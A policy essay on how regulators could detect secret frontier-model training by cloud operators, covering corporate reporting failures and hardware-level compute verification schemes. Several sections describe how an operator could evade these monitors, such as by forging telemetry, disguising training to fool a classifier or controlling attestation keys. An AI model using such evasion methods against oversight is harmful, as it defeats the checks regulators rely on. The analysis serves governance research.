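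Microsoft opened a second review. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the article, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft then cut off some services to the unit, which had been storing calls in the Netherlands since 2022, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026). Smith thanked the newspaper, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments to customers. Even the finished investigation relied only on Microsoft's business records, without anyone opening the files.

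Microsoft could more easily answer a regulator's questions about compute. It could not tell from the volume of storage what the recordings contained, but it can tell from its billing how many chips a tenant rents. A regulator would have more reason to worry about what happened inside the company. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reports that the head of the Israeli subsidiary left after headquarters investigated its work with the ministry. According to The Decoder, one issue was whether the subsidiary had been open enough with headquarters. A company's report may be wrong even when the people who sign it believe it, because colleagues have withheld information from them.

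In another case, Microsoft was reporting on itself. Companies that sell cloud services to the Pentagon must submit security plans describing how they protect its systems. Engineers in China helped Microsoft maintain those systems, supervised by US staff with security clearances, whom Microsoft called "digital escorts". The news organisation ProPublica obtained the 125-page plan that Microsoft submitted in February 2025. The plan describes how screened operators escort "non-screened personnel", but it does not mention that some of those personnel were in China or that Microsoft had any foreign engineers.

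Microsoft maintained that it had disclosed the arrangement, and the Pentagon's IT agency had accepted the plan. John Sherman, a former chief information officer of the Defense Department, blamed the failure partly on "not asking the perfect question to the vendor". A regulator that asks only about "frontier training runs" could likewise get an accurate but useless answer from an operator that calls its run an experiment.

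An outside assessor, Kratos, had also reviewed the plan. Microsoft hired and paid Kratos, as the government's process allows. A former Microsoft employee told ProPublica that this amounted to paying for the desired outcome, which Kratos strongly denied. ProPublica found that Pentagon officials had not noticed the escorts for about a decade. It reported that after its first articles, the department banned China-based staff from working on its systems and required companies to keep a digital record of maintenance by foreign engineers. This case is probably the best comparison for a hyperscaler's reports on its own training, because Microsoft was a large US operator with valuable government contracts to lose, and it was describing its own conduct to an authority with strong reasons to care.

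### A bank and a car maker

Know-your-customer rules for compute borrow from banking, where TD Bank monitored its customers very badly. In October 2024 the bank, the tenth largest in the United States, pleaded guilty to conspiring to neglect its money laundering controls and to file inaccurate reports on cash transactions (IRS, *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy*, 2024). The failures ran from January 2014 to October 2023 (ASIS International, *TD Bank Pled Guilty*), and the bank did not properly monitor trillions of dollars in transactions (ABA Journal, *DOJ announces $3B in fines for landmark money-laundering case*).

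Much of this was due to cost-cutting, and some to corruption. The bank restricted spending on its controls under what prosecutors called a "flat cost paradigm", according to Legal Newsline's *TD Bank pleads guilty in $1.8B resolution over money laundering violations* (2024). Courthouse News reports that launderers gave employees gift cards worth more than $57,000 to keep processing their deposits, and that clerks left the depositors' names out of the required reports. Management's neglect of the controls made it easier for staff to file false reports.

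An operator has fewer excuses than a bank because only a handful of its tenants are large enough to train a frontier model, while TD's staff had to pick out suspicious deposits among a vast number of ordinary ones. But an operator can underfund its compliance department just as easily, and the tenants it would have to report are among its best customers. The Treasury imposed an independent monitor on TD for four years as part of the settlement, according to Westfair Online, but only after nearly a decade of failure.

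Volkswagen, by contrast, deliberately deceived regulators. From about 2009 it sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during a test and turned them down on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by fitting portable instruments to cars and driving them on ordinary roads. Volkswagen offered technical excuses for more than a year, then admitted the deception in September 2015, when US regulators threatened not to approve its 2016 models.

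The regulators had tested the cars themselves, but Volkswagen knew what the test looked like and had written the software that responded to it. An operator that designs its own chips would have similar knowledge of any measurement taken through its own firmware. Cheating by an operator would be harder to expose, though. Anyone could buy a Volkswagen and drive it with instruments attached, but to detect a secret training run, outsiders would need some way of measuring the data centre, such as sensors on its power supply.

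### Whether the truth comes out within 90 days

People who trust the large operators can answer that these cases all became public, often at great cost to the company. TD Bank paid about $3 billion. Volkswagen pleaded guilty in the United States, courts there sent two of its employees to prison, and the affair cost the company more than $30 billion. Big companies have many employees, suppliers and legal opponents who could expose a false report. A chief executive who knows this history might well decide that a false report isn't worth the risk.

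The threat has to be large as well as credible. Suppose a secret model would be worth $5 billion to an operator with annual revenue of $400 billion. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of annual revenue would be $12 billion, so the expected fine exceeds the gain only if the chance of getting caught is above about 42%. Prison sentences and lost contracts add to the deterrent, but they also depend on detection.

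Detection was slow in all of the cases.

| Case | What went wrong | How long it took | What brought it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, pace of research | Public report left out the company's doubts | 83 days from the report to METR's review | Evaluators with inside access |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | Late discovery and late disclosure | 83 days from the breach to the email | OpenAI's own search of past runs |
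| Anthropic, weapons filters | Unnoticed gap in a safeguard | About 15 months from its start to disclosure | The company itself |
| Microsoft, Israeli military | First review missed a customer's misuse | About three years, by press accounts | Journalists' sources |
| Volkswagen | Software that cheated on tests | About six years | Road tests by a university |
| TD Bank | Neglected controls and false reports | Almost ten years of failures | Federal investigation |
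| Microsoft, Pentagon | Security plan left out engineers in China | About a decade | Journalists |

The two quickest cases took 83 days, which would leave one week of a 90-day run. In both, the company cooperated, by opening its records to METR or by reporting on itself. When outsiders had to find the truth without the company's help, it took years. The list is not a fair sample, because neither small errors that a company corrects within a week nor undiscovered lies make the news. Still, it gives no reason to expect ordinary exposure to stop a three-month run.

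Suppliers and power companies might notice a new building, but a secret run could use an existing one. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, and a data centre draws roughly twice as much power as its chips, according to Epoch AI, so 38,000 H100s would use about 54 megawatts. That demand would be conspicuous at a new site, but power use would hardly change at a site where the same chips had been serving chatbots the month before. Lawsuits can force a company to produce internal documents, but only if someone knows enough to sue.

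The best hope of learning about the run quickly is that staff report it. Suppose 50 people know about the run, and each has a 1% chance of reporting it each month. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one has reported it is about 40% after one month and 78% after three. If only ten people know, the figures fall to 10% and 26%. The 1% is invented, and colleagues under the same boss and the same confidentiality agreement don't decide independently, so the true chance could be much lower.

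The regulator also has to act on a tip while the chips are still running. Services Australia needed five days to confirm a flaw in its own portal after OpenAI described it. Confirming an accusation against a company that denies it would take longer, particularly if the regulator first had to obtain the records. This delay is tolerable under a law that only attaches duties to large models, because the regulator can impose the duties late and add a fine. Under a pause, the regulator would need the power to halt a suspected run before proving the case. At $2 per chip-hour, stopping 38,000 H100s would cost about $1.8 million a day in lost rent, which a government could afford to reimburse if the suspicion turned out to be wrong.

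## Chip-level checks that do not rely on the operator's word

A regulator who could read evidence of a secret training run directly from the chips would not have to wait for an employee or journalist to expose it. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), named after a 2022 DeepMind language model, describes a way for a verifier to check a chip owner it does not trust. Shavit assumes that the owner will break the rules whenever it can still appear to comply. The owner may be a company facing a domestic regulator or a government facing a treaty partner, and it may employ professional hackers. The scheme does not need an honest cloud operator between the developer and the regulator, so it also applies to a company that trains models on its own machines.

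### Snapshots of a model in training

A model's *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts. During a large run, each chip holds some of them in its memory. Shavit proposes to use them as evidence:

1. At random moments, the firmware briefly freezes the chip and copies the weights in its memory to the operator's storage. Random timing stops the operator from preparing for the copy.
2. The firmware computes a fingerprint of the copy. It keeps this on the chip, where nothing else can overwrite it, or signs it and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts.
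3. The operator keeps a *training transcript*, a record of the data, settings and intermediate versions of each model.
4. Inspectors pick chips at random, check them for tampering and read the fingerprints. For each fingerprint, the operator must produce a transcript of training that would have led to exactly those weights.

Sampling chips at random doesn't help if the only evidence about each one is a job record that someone has altered. Snapshots taken by the chips themselves give the inspector better evidence. In Shavit's example, each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, so about 95% of the chips in a run would take at least one in a month. The inspector would then need to sample about 320 chips instead of 300 to have a 90% chance of catching a secret 90-day run in a fleet of five million.

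Shavit calculates that inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 chips a year to detect a much smaller run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP hidden anywhere among ten million chips worldwide. If each inspector examined 1,000 a year, that would take 232 people. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency had about 280 active inspectors in 2021.

The calculation has gaps. A snapshot from early in a run does not prove anything illegal, because the operator could have stopped there, so the guarantee covers only runs of at least twice the threshold. A verifier can compensate by halving the threshold. Repeating a whole run to check its transcript would take as much computing as the run itself, and Shavit leaves a confidential test that needs less computing partly to future research. AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, which has no model weights to record. Shavit would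 exempt some chips until someone finds a reliable way to recognise training.

The verifier also has to trust whoever signs the firmware. Shavit notes in a footnote that the chipmaker and the owner could collude to switch off the logging. The scheme is still a proposal, and later work has mostly focused on narrower problems, starting with how to identify the chip that is responding.

### Signed identity and attestation

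Some commercial products already use attestation. Nvidia describes how it works in Fleet Intelligence, its monitoring service. A software agent on the operator's server requests firmware measurements from the GPU. The GPU signs the measurements with a certificate that traces back to Nvidia's root of trust, and the agent sends them to an Nvidia service. That service compares them with reference values Nvidia produced when it built the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or on request.

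Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence offers attestation for the company's two newest generations of data-centre chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. For the older generation that includes the H100, it provides monitoring but not attestation. However, Intel runs a separate service that can verify attestations from the H100 and the Blackwell-generation B200. A regulator could use someone other than Nvidia to check the result, although the check would still depend on keys that Nvidia put in the chips.

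Passing the check shows that a chip is genuine and runs approved firmware. If a regulator had an independent list of the chips delivered to an operator, it could request a signature from each one and investigate any that did not return it. This would help detect a false inventory, but the operator could still misreport what the chips were used for. A secret training run doesn't need altered firmware, so every chip in the run could pass the check every day for three months.

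Other chip-level checks need attestation to be useful. A regulator can't rely on a signed usage reading without knowing which firmware produced it. CNAS warns that commercial security features usually aren't designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker who has physical access to the hardware, as every operator does.

### Location by signal delay

A location check uses the same signature and adds a stopwatch:

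1. A *landmark server* in a known place sends the chip a fresh random number.
2. The chip signs the number and sends it back.
3. The server measures how long the exchange took. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within four milliseconds is at most 400 kilometres away.
4. Other landmark servers repeat the test and narrow down the area.

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that officials can use the delay in a chip's response to rule out places that are too far away. An operator can make the chip seem more distant by delaying the response, but not closer, because a signal can't travel faster than light. To make a chip in China seem to be in Malaysia, the operator would need another device in Malaysia to answer with the chip's key.

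*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel) proposes identifying a GPU by small differences in its hardware, because someone with physical access might extract the key. The proof of concept re-identified up to 100% of GPUs in small tests. Ordinary location checks are further along. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports a demonstration on Nvidia H100s, and Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence now also uses signal delays to check location. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that existing chips would need only a firmware update, and that fewer than 500 landmark servers could give good accuracy worldwide.

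The most thorough assessment is CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, which Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen published in September 2026. They compared signal timing with physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and other ways of locating a chip, such as GPS. They wanted a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and Feldgoise told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that only signal timing and physical inspections met all four criteria. The researchers then simulated more than ten million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal timing did.

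CSET concludes that the US government could introduce such a system at a "feasible but non-trivial cost", with inspectors to follow up the leads. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the research institute IAPS, is less cautious, estimating that a software-only scheme would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. CSET also thinks supporters have paid too little attention to the method's serious shortcomings. Voltgrid News notes that the method's best accuracy, about 20 miles, is too coarse to tell nearby data centres apart. In northern Virginia, where dozens of data centres stand close together, an operator could move chips to a neighbouring site undetected.

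CSET studied location checks as a way to catch smugglers, who by one estimate took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Knowing where a chip is doesn't reveal what its lawful owner runs on it. If Google secretly trained a model in Iowa, a location check would show only that the chips were in Iowa. The check would help catch an operator that had misreported its sites or a government that had moved chips to a distant military base, but not ordinary in-house training.

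### Signed usage meters

Measuring how much a chip has computed would be more useful for this purpose. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how a chip could take this measurement and prove that the figure came from that chip. The report grew out of a 2024 workshop of specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy.

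A meter counts clock cycles or another sign of computation, ideally in an area the operator's software can't reach. The chip signs the reading as it would an attestation, and the verifier adds it to the readings from the other chips.

Checking the chips' signed readings would catch an operator that understated utilisation by even one percentage point. It would also help enforce a limit on the total compute a company may use. If CAISI set such a limit for Google, its evaluators could start with the signed readings rather than Google's own count.

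The total is much less informative about a single model. Five million H100s at 34% utilisation perform about 1.3 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP in 90 days, enough for 130 training runs of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Most of that computation would be lawful, such as answering users' questions and training declared models. Even a perfectly accurate total would be the same whether or not 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP of it went into a secret model.

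The verifier would also need to know which chips worked together. O'Gara and colleagues suggest giving each chip a cryptographic identity and letting it exchange data only with chips whose identities it has checked. This could provide a record of each cluster or limit its size. But developers are getting better at training one model across separate sites with slower connections, so cluster boundaries may become less meaningful. Data centres also use many network designs and constantly replace broken parts, so a fixed list of permitted connections would soon be out of date.

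Chips already have counters, signing keys and protected areas, but a tamper-resistant meter that a regulator could rely on is still a proposal.

### Recognising training from telemetry

A verifier might also look for signs that a chip is training a model. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses nine counters available on every recent Nvidia GPU. They show how busy the processor and memory are, how much memory is in use, the power draw, the temperature, two clock speeds, and the data flowing in and out. Reading the counters once a second, as the study did, doesn't noticeably slow the chip or reveal the model or its data. An earlier method that used a detailed profiling tool added at least 1,200% to the running time.

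Training differs physically from running a finished model. In both cases, the chip passes data forwards through the model to get an answer, but training adds a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Training on a given amount of text therefore needs about three times as much energy as running a finished model on it. A developer can move this energy use around, but can't get rid of it without giving up the adjustments that improve the model.

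Rahman and Tajdari consider two adversaries. The first, a *cloud tenant*, is the adversary in Heim and colleagues' scheme. It rents GPUs and controls its own software, but not the operating system underneath or the hardware. The cloud operator reads the counters to find out whether the tenant is training. The second, a *hardware operator*, is a hyperscaler that controls all the software and wants to hide from an outside regulator that it is training its own model.

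The researchers recorded 1,404 runs, about 117 GPU-hours, on nine GPU models from four generations. There were 867 training runs, 352 inference runs and 185 runs of other work, such as scientific simulation and video rendering. In 421 of the training runs, they tried to disguise the work as something else. They then trained a classifier to distinguish training from everything else.

The classifier was right 98.2% of the time across the whole collection. It recognised 98.9% of training workloads and wrongly flagged about 3% of other workloads as training. Readings as short as five seconds worked almost as well as longer ones. The classifier still scored at least 99.8% when tested on a GPU model that had been left out of its training data.

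To make the test harder, Rahman and Tajdari acted as both attacker and defender for five rounds. In each round they devised disguises that exploited the classifier's weaknesses and then retrained it on them, ending with 20 families of disguise. The classifier caught every family it had already seen. It did less well on families left out of its training, a test that is closer to facing an inventive opponent. On these, it averaged 95.2% when the attackers had not studied its inner workings. The two hardest families came from attackers who had studied an earlier version, and it averaged 87% on one and 43% on the other, slightly worse than a coin toss.

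Rahman and Tajdari compare this last situation to a developer stealing the regulator's classifier. A tenant would need a serious break-in to do that, but a hyperscaler might find it easier if the regulator's software ran on the hyperscaler's servers. The regulator would therefore have to protect the program as well as the readings.

The classifier did better on larger jobs. It detected at least 99.6% of the disguised work spread over several GPUs, even when the type of disguise was absent from its training data, because chips that train together exchange data in distinctive patterns. Disguises also waste computing time, and Rahman and Tajdari think the waste would be prohibitive for a frontier model. But the largest machine they tested had eight GPUs, while a secret run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP might use 38,000. They also tested no Google TPUs or Amazon Trainium chips, so the method may not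 work as well on the chips of most interest for in-house training.

False alarms would also be a problem in a large fleet. If all five million chips were doing other work and the classifier wrongly flagged 3% of them, it would flag about 150,000 at any moment, four times as many as the secret run uses. An inspector would need to look for connected groups of chips that were flagged for weeks. Some groups would belong to training runs the operator had declared, so the inspector would have to match each group to a declared model. The method would be simplest during a pause, when there should be no large training runs.

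Against a tenant, the classifier can work with the operator's ordinary readings, because the tenant can't change them. Against the operator, Rahman and Tajdari's result depends on two guarantees from the hardware:

- The operator can't switch off the readings or alter them.
- The operator can't insert false readings into the channel through which the monitor receives them.

Without safeguards, an operator could change a high power reading to a low one, or send the regulator a reading from an innocent job instead. Rahman and Tajdari would therefore have a protected component read the counters, and have the chip sign the readings in a way that prevents the operator from reusing earlier ones. The monitoring software would also have to provide proof that nobody had replaced it with a version that labelled everything harmless.

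The classifier is a working prototype, but the hardware it would need to work against an uncooperative operator is still a proposal. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence also relies partly on the operator. Nvidia says the GPU signs measurements of its firmware, but a program on the operator's server collects the telemetry. This design suits a customer looking for overheating chips, but it is much less suitable for a regulator who suspects that customer of breaking the rules.

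### Licences that limit the work

An offline licence stops or slows a chip once it has done a permitted amount of work, so it can prevent a violation that the verifier would otherwise have to detect. The designer builds a licensing authority's public key into the chip. The authority signs a licence for a certain amount of computation, and the chip accepts it only if the signature is valid. A meter deducts the chip's work from that amount as it runs, and a counter that can only go up prevents the operator from using the same licence twice.

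A licence that meters the work of an AI chip remains a proposal, but CNAS notes that some commercial chips already have simpler licences that control particular features. Shavit mentions that Nvidia once used signed firmware to limit cryptocurrency mining on its graphics cards.

Licensing could make smuggled chips useless once their allowance of operations ran out. It would do little about secret in-house training, because Google would need licences for its ordinary work anyway, and a chip that only counts operations would let it use the same allowance for a secret run. Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring a licence only for certain work, such as training above a compute threshold. That would leave other uses unrestricted, but the chip would need some way to recognise the restricted work.

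A licence is also no protection against the government that issues it.

### A guarantee processor that keeps receipts

None of these meters or licences connects a given amount of computation with a particular model. The second processor in Petrie and colleagues' proposal would. They call their design *flexHEG*, for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantee". The guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world, so it can follow partial results as they move from one chip to another:

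1. When a chip passes on a partial result, such as a set of updated weights, its guarantee processor attaches a signed receipt stating how many FLOP went into it.
2. The next chip adds its own work. Its guarantee processor issues a new receipt for the total, keeping track of where each part came from so that nothing counts twice.
3. The finished model has a chain of receipts that goes back to its random starting weights.
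4. The guarantee processors reduce the chain to one signed statement, for instance that the model took less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

The receipts could also help prove that a secret model does not exist. An operator would present receipts for everything its chips had done, and the guarantee processors would confirm when chips had been idle. An auditor could then account for the fleet's whole capacity without relying on the operator's figures, and even a secret run that used less than 1% of that capacity would leave some of it unaccounted for. The method works only if the auditor knows about all the chips and each has a guarantee processor.

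The same receipts could show which data went into a model, or how it was trained. Petrie and colleagues would also let the guarantee processor block work that broke a rule, but they treat this as optional. Receipts might be enough for checking a US hyperscaler, since a regulator who finds an unlawful run can go to court to stop it.

A full flexHEG exists only as a proposal. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect that strong physical security and sophisticated checks could take several years. One remaining problem is how to count computation that enters a run as data, for example when other models have used a lot of compute to prepare the training material. The guarantee processor also can't detect people's intentions, since the same computation can find a software flaw for someone who wants to repair it or exploit it.

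Simpler versions could come sooner. A modified network card could act as the guarantee processor for a whole server, with locks, seals and cameras in place of a tamper-proof enclosure. Researchers have already used the security features of existing chips to build a prototype that tests a model without revealing the model to the tester or the test to the developer. Petrie and colleagues think early flexHEG devices would probably still need occasional physical inspections, because nobody could justify complete trust in a new technology.

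### Whom the verifier still has to trust

A chip-level check that does not rely on the operator's word still relies on four other parties. The chip designer could build a meter that undercounts. The firmware signer could approve firmware that undercounts. The key holder could sign false readings or enable someone else to sign them. The reader of the output could overlook a failed check or keep quiet about it.

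| Mechanism | What a valid result proves | Where it helps | Whom the verifier must trust | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight snapshots | Which weights a sampled chip held at random moments | In-house training, misreporting | Designer, firmware signer, inspectors | Proposal |
| Signed identity and attestation | The chip is genuine and runs approved firmware | Misreported inventories | Designer, key holder, firmware signer, reader | In products |
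| Location by signal delay | The chip is within a certain distance of a server | Misreported sites, chips moved on a government's orders | Key holder, whoever runs the servers | Demonstrated on H100s; Nvidia's tool in use |
| Signed usage meter | How much work the chip did | Misreported totals, limits on in-house compute | Designer, firmware signer, key holder | Proposal using existing components |
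| Telemetry classifier | The chip was probably training | In-house training passed off as other work | The same parties as for the meter, and whoever runs the classifier | Working prototype; protected readings are a proposal |
| Offline licence | The chip did no more work than the licence allowed | Total in-house compute, smuggled chips | Licence issuer, designer, firmware signer | Feature licences in products; metered AI licences are a proposal |
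| flexHEG | How much work went into a model, and that none is missing | In-house training, misreporting, compulsion if rival states share control | Makers of the enclosure and processor, and whoever controls the rules and keys | Proposal |

Against a government that can compel companies, all these mechanisms are only as good as the parties in the fourth column.

A domestic regulator has an easier task. If Microsoft trains a model on Nvidia GPUs, the meter at least comes from a different company than the one being checked. Nvidia would have a commercial reason to keep a large customer happy, but it would risk its other business by helping that customer deceive the government. This separation is lost when a hyperscaler designs its own chips.

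Nvidia currently designs its chips, produces their firmware, controls the root of trust and checks the attestation results itself. Intel's service shows that someone else can do the checking. For location checks, CSET recommends that a third party certified by the Bureau of Industry and Security run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. It also wants one body to be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several changes of owner. According to Voltgrid News, Nvidia has said its tool will support the bureau's audits, but not whether officials will receive the data at other times.

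The regulator also needs a rule for chips that don't respond, since an operator could disconnect chips deliberately and claim they had broken down. Shavit would treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, as financial auditors do, but the regulator would first have to decide how many unresponsive chips amounted to a refusal.

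## When the operator owns, houses or designs the chip

Which companies a regulator has to trust depends on whose chips the operator uses. Every operator keeps the chips in its own building and runs the software that collects their readings. When Microsoft trains a model on Nvidia GPUs, Nvidia designs the chips, signs their firmware and holds their keys, whereas Google does all three when it trains Gemini on its own TPUs. If the operator designed the chips, a signed statement from one of those chips is the operator vouching for itself.

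### The software that reads the chip

*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) warns that the operator could invent a chip's readings or replay old ones, because the operator controls the program that collects them. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026), Monfared, Ganji and colleagues add that whoever controls the server can reset, forge or suppress the counters on current GPUs, including the H100.

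Signed readings solve this problem, because the operator's software only relays them. Google already does this inside its own data centres. Google Cloud's *Remote attestation of disaggregated machines* describes a controller on each server that passes the verifier's requests to the server's security components and returns their signed responses. Google doesn't need to trust the controller, because it can't change a response without invalidating the signature. The controller could drop a response, but the verifier would detect that.

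### The chip in the operator's building

A signature can be trusted only while the key inside the chip is secure, and the chip may spend years in a building where no outsider watches the technicians. Monfared and colleagues (2026) cite 2025 research showing that someone who has a server in their possession can defeat some current protections.

Monfared and colleagues note that Nvidia explicitly excludes advanced physical attacks from its current protections. That is reasonable for a cloud tenant, who mostly worries about a dishonest administrator or another customer and expects the operator to secure the building. A regulator checking the operator would need protection against physical attacks by the operator itself.

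Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* considers the risk that Google's own technicians might steal a drive, attach a malicious device or install altered firmware. The design therefore treats every cable, connector and circuit board outside the chip's own package as untrusted, and Google's data centres have metal detectors to catch people carrying out storage media. These measures make tampering hard for a technician acting alone, but they don't help if management ordered it.

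The number of chips in a large training run gives a regulator some protection. If each chip has its own key, breaking one chip lets the operator forge statements from that chip alone. If each chip took an engineer one working day to break, preparing 38,000 H100s, enough for a 90-day run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, would take about 150 engineers a year, and any of them might reveal the work. But the operator could practise on a hundred chips for $3.4 million, and a flaw common to every chip of the same model might save it most of the work. O'Gara and colleagues list protection against well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, among the problems that still need research.

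### How confidential computing divides trust

Confidential computing already assumes that a customer may not trust the operator. It normally involves three parties: a customer with secret data, an operator with the machines, and a vendor that made the chip. Before sending any data, the customer checks the chip's attestation against the vendor's certificate. Nvidia describes a version that treats the host operating system, the hypervisor (software that divides a machine among customers) and the cloud provider as potential threats.

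The tenant still has to trust the vendor, Nvidia. But Nvidia doesn't run the data centre and the operator doesn't have Nvidia's keys, so the two would have to work together to read the tenant's data, unless one of them broke the protection.

*Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) describes how Apple used this arrangement to extend Private Cloud Compute, its service for handling AI requests privately, to Google Cloud. Google runs the machines, while security features in Intel processors and Nvidia GPUs isolate Apple's work. The host software is open source so that others can inspect it. Google's Titan security chip still helps establish that each machine started correctly, so the chain of trust still includes the operator.

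Google Cloud also offers Intel's service as an outside verifier for customers who don't want the operator to check the attestation, under the heading "Operator-independent attestation". Google says industries such as healthcare may require this separation of duties. A regulator could reasonably ask for the same separation, but an outside verifier for a TPU would still be checking signatures against Google's keys.

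Nvidia's H100 GPU signs its own reports, whereas the TPU v5p, which Google used to train Gemini 2.5, relies on Google's Titan chip as the root of trust for the whole server (dotmagazine, 2026). Google is then both the vendor and the operator, so a dishonest operator would not need another company's help to cheat.

### What Google's attestation proves

Google attests its own data-centre machines and decides which results count as correct. Its control system writes and signs a policy for each machine, listing the firmware each security component should run and the fingerprints it should report. Before a machine receives work, Google's verifier compares the machine's signed fingerprints with that policy. If they match, the machine receives data and the credentials it needs for the job; otherwise, it goes to an automated repair system.

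Google says most failures come from bugs in software updates. The main threats it lists for the wider security architecture are outside attackers and rogue insiders with physical or remote access. The list does not include Google's management, and a company designing security for itself has little reason to include it.

A secret training run ordered by management would pass this check even if it needed special firmware, because Google's engineers could add that firmware to the policy. The check would correctly show that each machine was running what Google intended, but a regulator could not use it to tell whether Google's intentions were lawful.

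An outside review of a related system reached a similar conclusion. Google's *Private AI Compute* lists "No access" among the features of a service that processes personal data on TPUs. Google hired the security company NCC Group to examine the service. In *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) concluded that it protects users well against malicious employees and limits the risk of exposure "unless Google, as a whole organization, decides to do so".

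They considered this unavoidable. A chip needs access to the data it processes, so whoever designs and builds the chip can add a hidden way to get the data out. Cryptographers have two possible answers. *Fully homomorphic encryption* computes on data that stays encrypted, and *multi-party computation* splits a task among several companies, none of which sees the whole. Both can handle small jobs such as creating a digital signature, but running a modern AI model takes millions to billions of times more computation. Anderson and colleagues also describe an easier route than altering the chip, in which Google could make Borg Prime, the central system that approves its servers, give false credentials to a modified server.

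Google paid for the review, so the reviewers had little reason to exaggerate Google's power over users' data. The review was about keeping data secret, while a regulator would want an accurate count of computation. The same argument applies to both, because a designer who can add a hidden way to leak data can also make a meter undercount.

| | Apple's AI service on Google Cloud | Google's Private AI Compute | Google training its own model |
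|---|---|---|---|
| Who wants assurance | Apple and its users | Google's users | A regulator |
| Who runs the machines | Google | Google | Google |
| Who designed the AI chip | Nvidia | Google | Google |
| Who could cheat without breaking the hardware's protection | Google together with a chip vendor | Google alone | Google alone |

### Open designs and outside review

A company that designs its own chip can still use a root of trust that others have inspected. *Caliptra* is a security block that chip designers can build into data-centre processors to measure firmware and sign the results. Microsoft says it founded the project with AMD, Google and Nvidia in 2022. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025) explains that the specification, the code describing the circuits and the firmware are all public. The four founders sit on a technical committee that decides major issues by a three-quarters vote,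 so any three can overrule the fourth if each has one vote.

Google lists TPUs among the chips Caliptra is meant for. Its Titan chips, which protect a whole server or other equipment, use a separate open project, *OpenTitan*. Open designs let outsiders look for weaknesses, and Google's competitors have a reason to object to a hidden function in a component they also use. The extra cost to Google is small because it already takes part in both projects.

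Reading Caliptra's code doesn't show whether the factory built that design or what the rest of the TPU does. Google decides how to connect Caliptra to the TPU and which firmware it measures. Caliptra also doesn't count training operations, so a regulator would need a separate meter with an equally open design. Microsoft says newer versions of Caliptra let a device's owner endorse the code the device runs. This adds a check by a second company when the owner buys its chips from a vendor, but Google is both the vendor and the owner of its TPUs.

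An outside laboratory could examine the rest of the chip by reviewing Google's confidential designs. NCC Group spent 21 person-days on the architecture of Private AI Compute and 64 on selected components, but did not fully review the TPU's circuits. Even at $3,000 per person-day, the whole project of 100 person-days would have cost $300,000, so a hyperscaler could afford one many times larger. A bigger drawback is that the review would expose valuable trade secrets. The reviewers would also have to work quickly, since Google introduced four TPU systems in 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units*.

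Google announced the TPU 8tx on 9 November in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026). It uses AMD's EPYC processors as hosts instead of Arm-based ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reworks TPU silicon into specialized systems for agents and security*. A signed statement from an AMD host could give outsiders some evidence about the host's software that doesn't depend on Google's keys. However, Google still designs the TPU itself. It recommends the 8tx for confidential inference and small-scale training, and the TPU 8t for large-scale training, so AMD's involvement would help least with a secret frontier training run.

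### Supervised and divided keys

Google already installs keys with great care. Google Cloud's *Titan hardware chip* describes a secure room at the contractor that assembles and tests Titan chips. Four cameras monitor the room, and nobody is inside while the automated process runs. Each chip generates its own secret and burns it into fuses. A provisioning device called a Scribe has no access to the secret, but it signs a record of the matching public key. The record goes into a Google database. When Google later installs a server, it can check that the server's Titan chip is in the database.

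An outsider such as a regulator could supervise this process without redesigning it, by inspecting the room, checking the Scribe's software and receiving its own copy of every record. Google could not then add a counterfeit chip to the official list unnoticed. Google's description mentions no such outsider, so for now only Google observes the key installation.

Supervision would have to be automatic, because Broadcom has been shipping almost 9,000 TPUs a day and inspectors couldn't watch each one. It would also come too late for chips already in use. Google extended its Titanium security architecture to TPU hardware only with the sixth generation, so the v5p chips that trained Gemini 2.5 predate it. A regulator might have to fit extra devices to such chips or rely on evidence from elsewhere.

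The key that signs firmware needs protection throughout the chip's life, since whoever holds it could replace an accurate meter with a false one. For Titan firmware, Google keeps the key offline and requires a quorum (a minimum number of people) to approve its use. If they all work for Google, this gives a regulator little assurance. A better rule might require approval from Google and at least one of two outsiders, such as a government agency and an independent laboratory, so that neither Google nor the outsiders could change the firmware alone.

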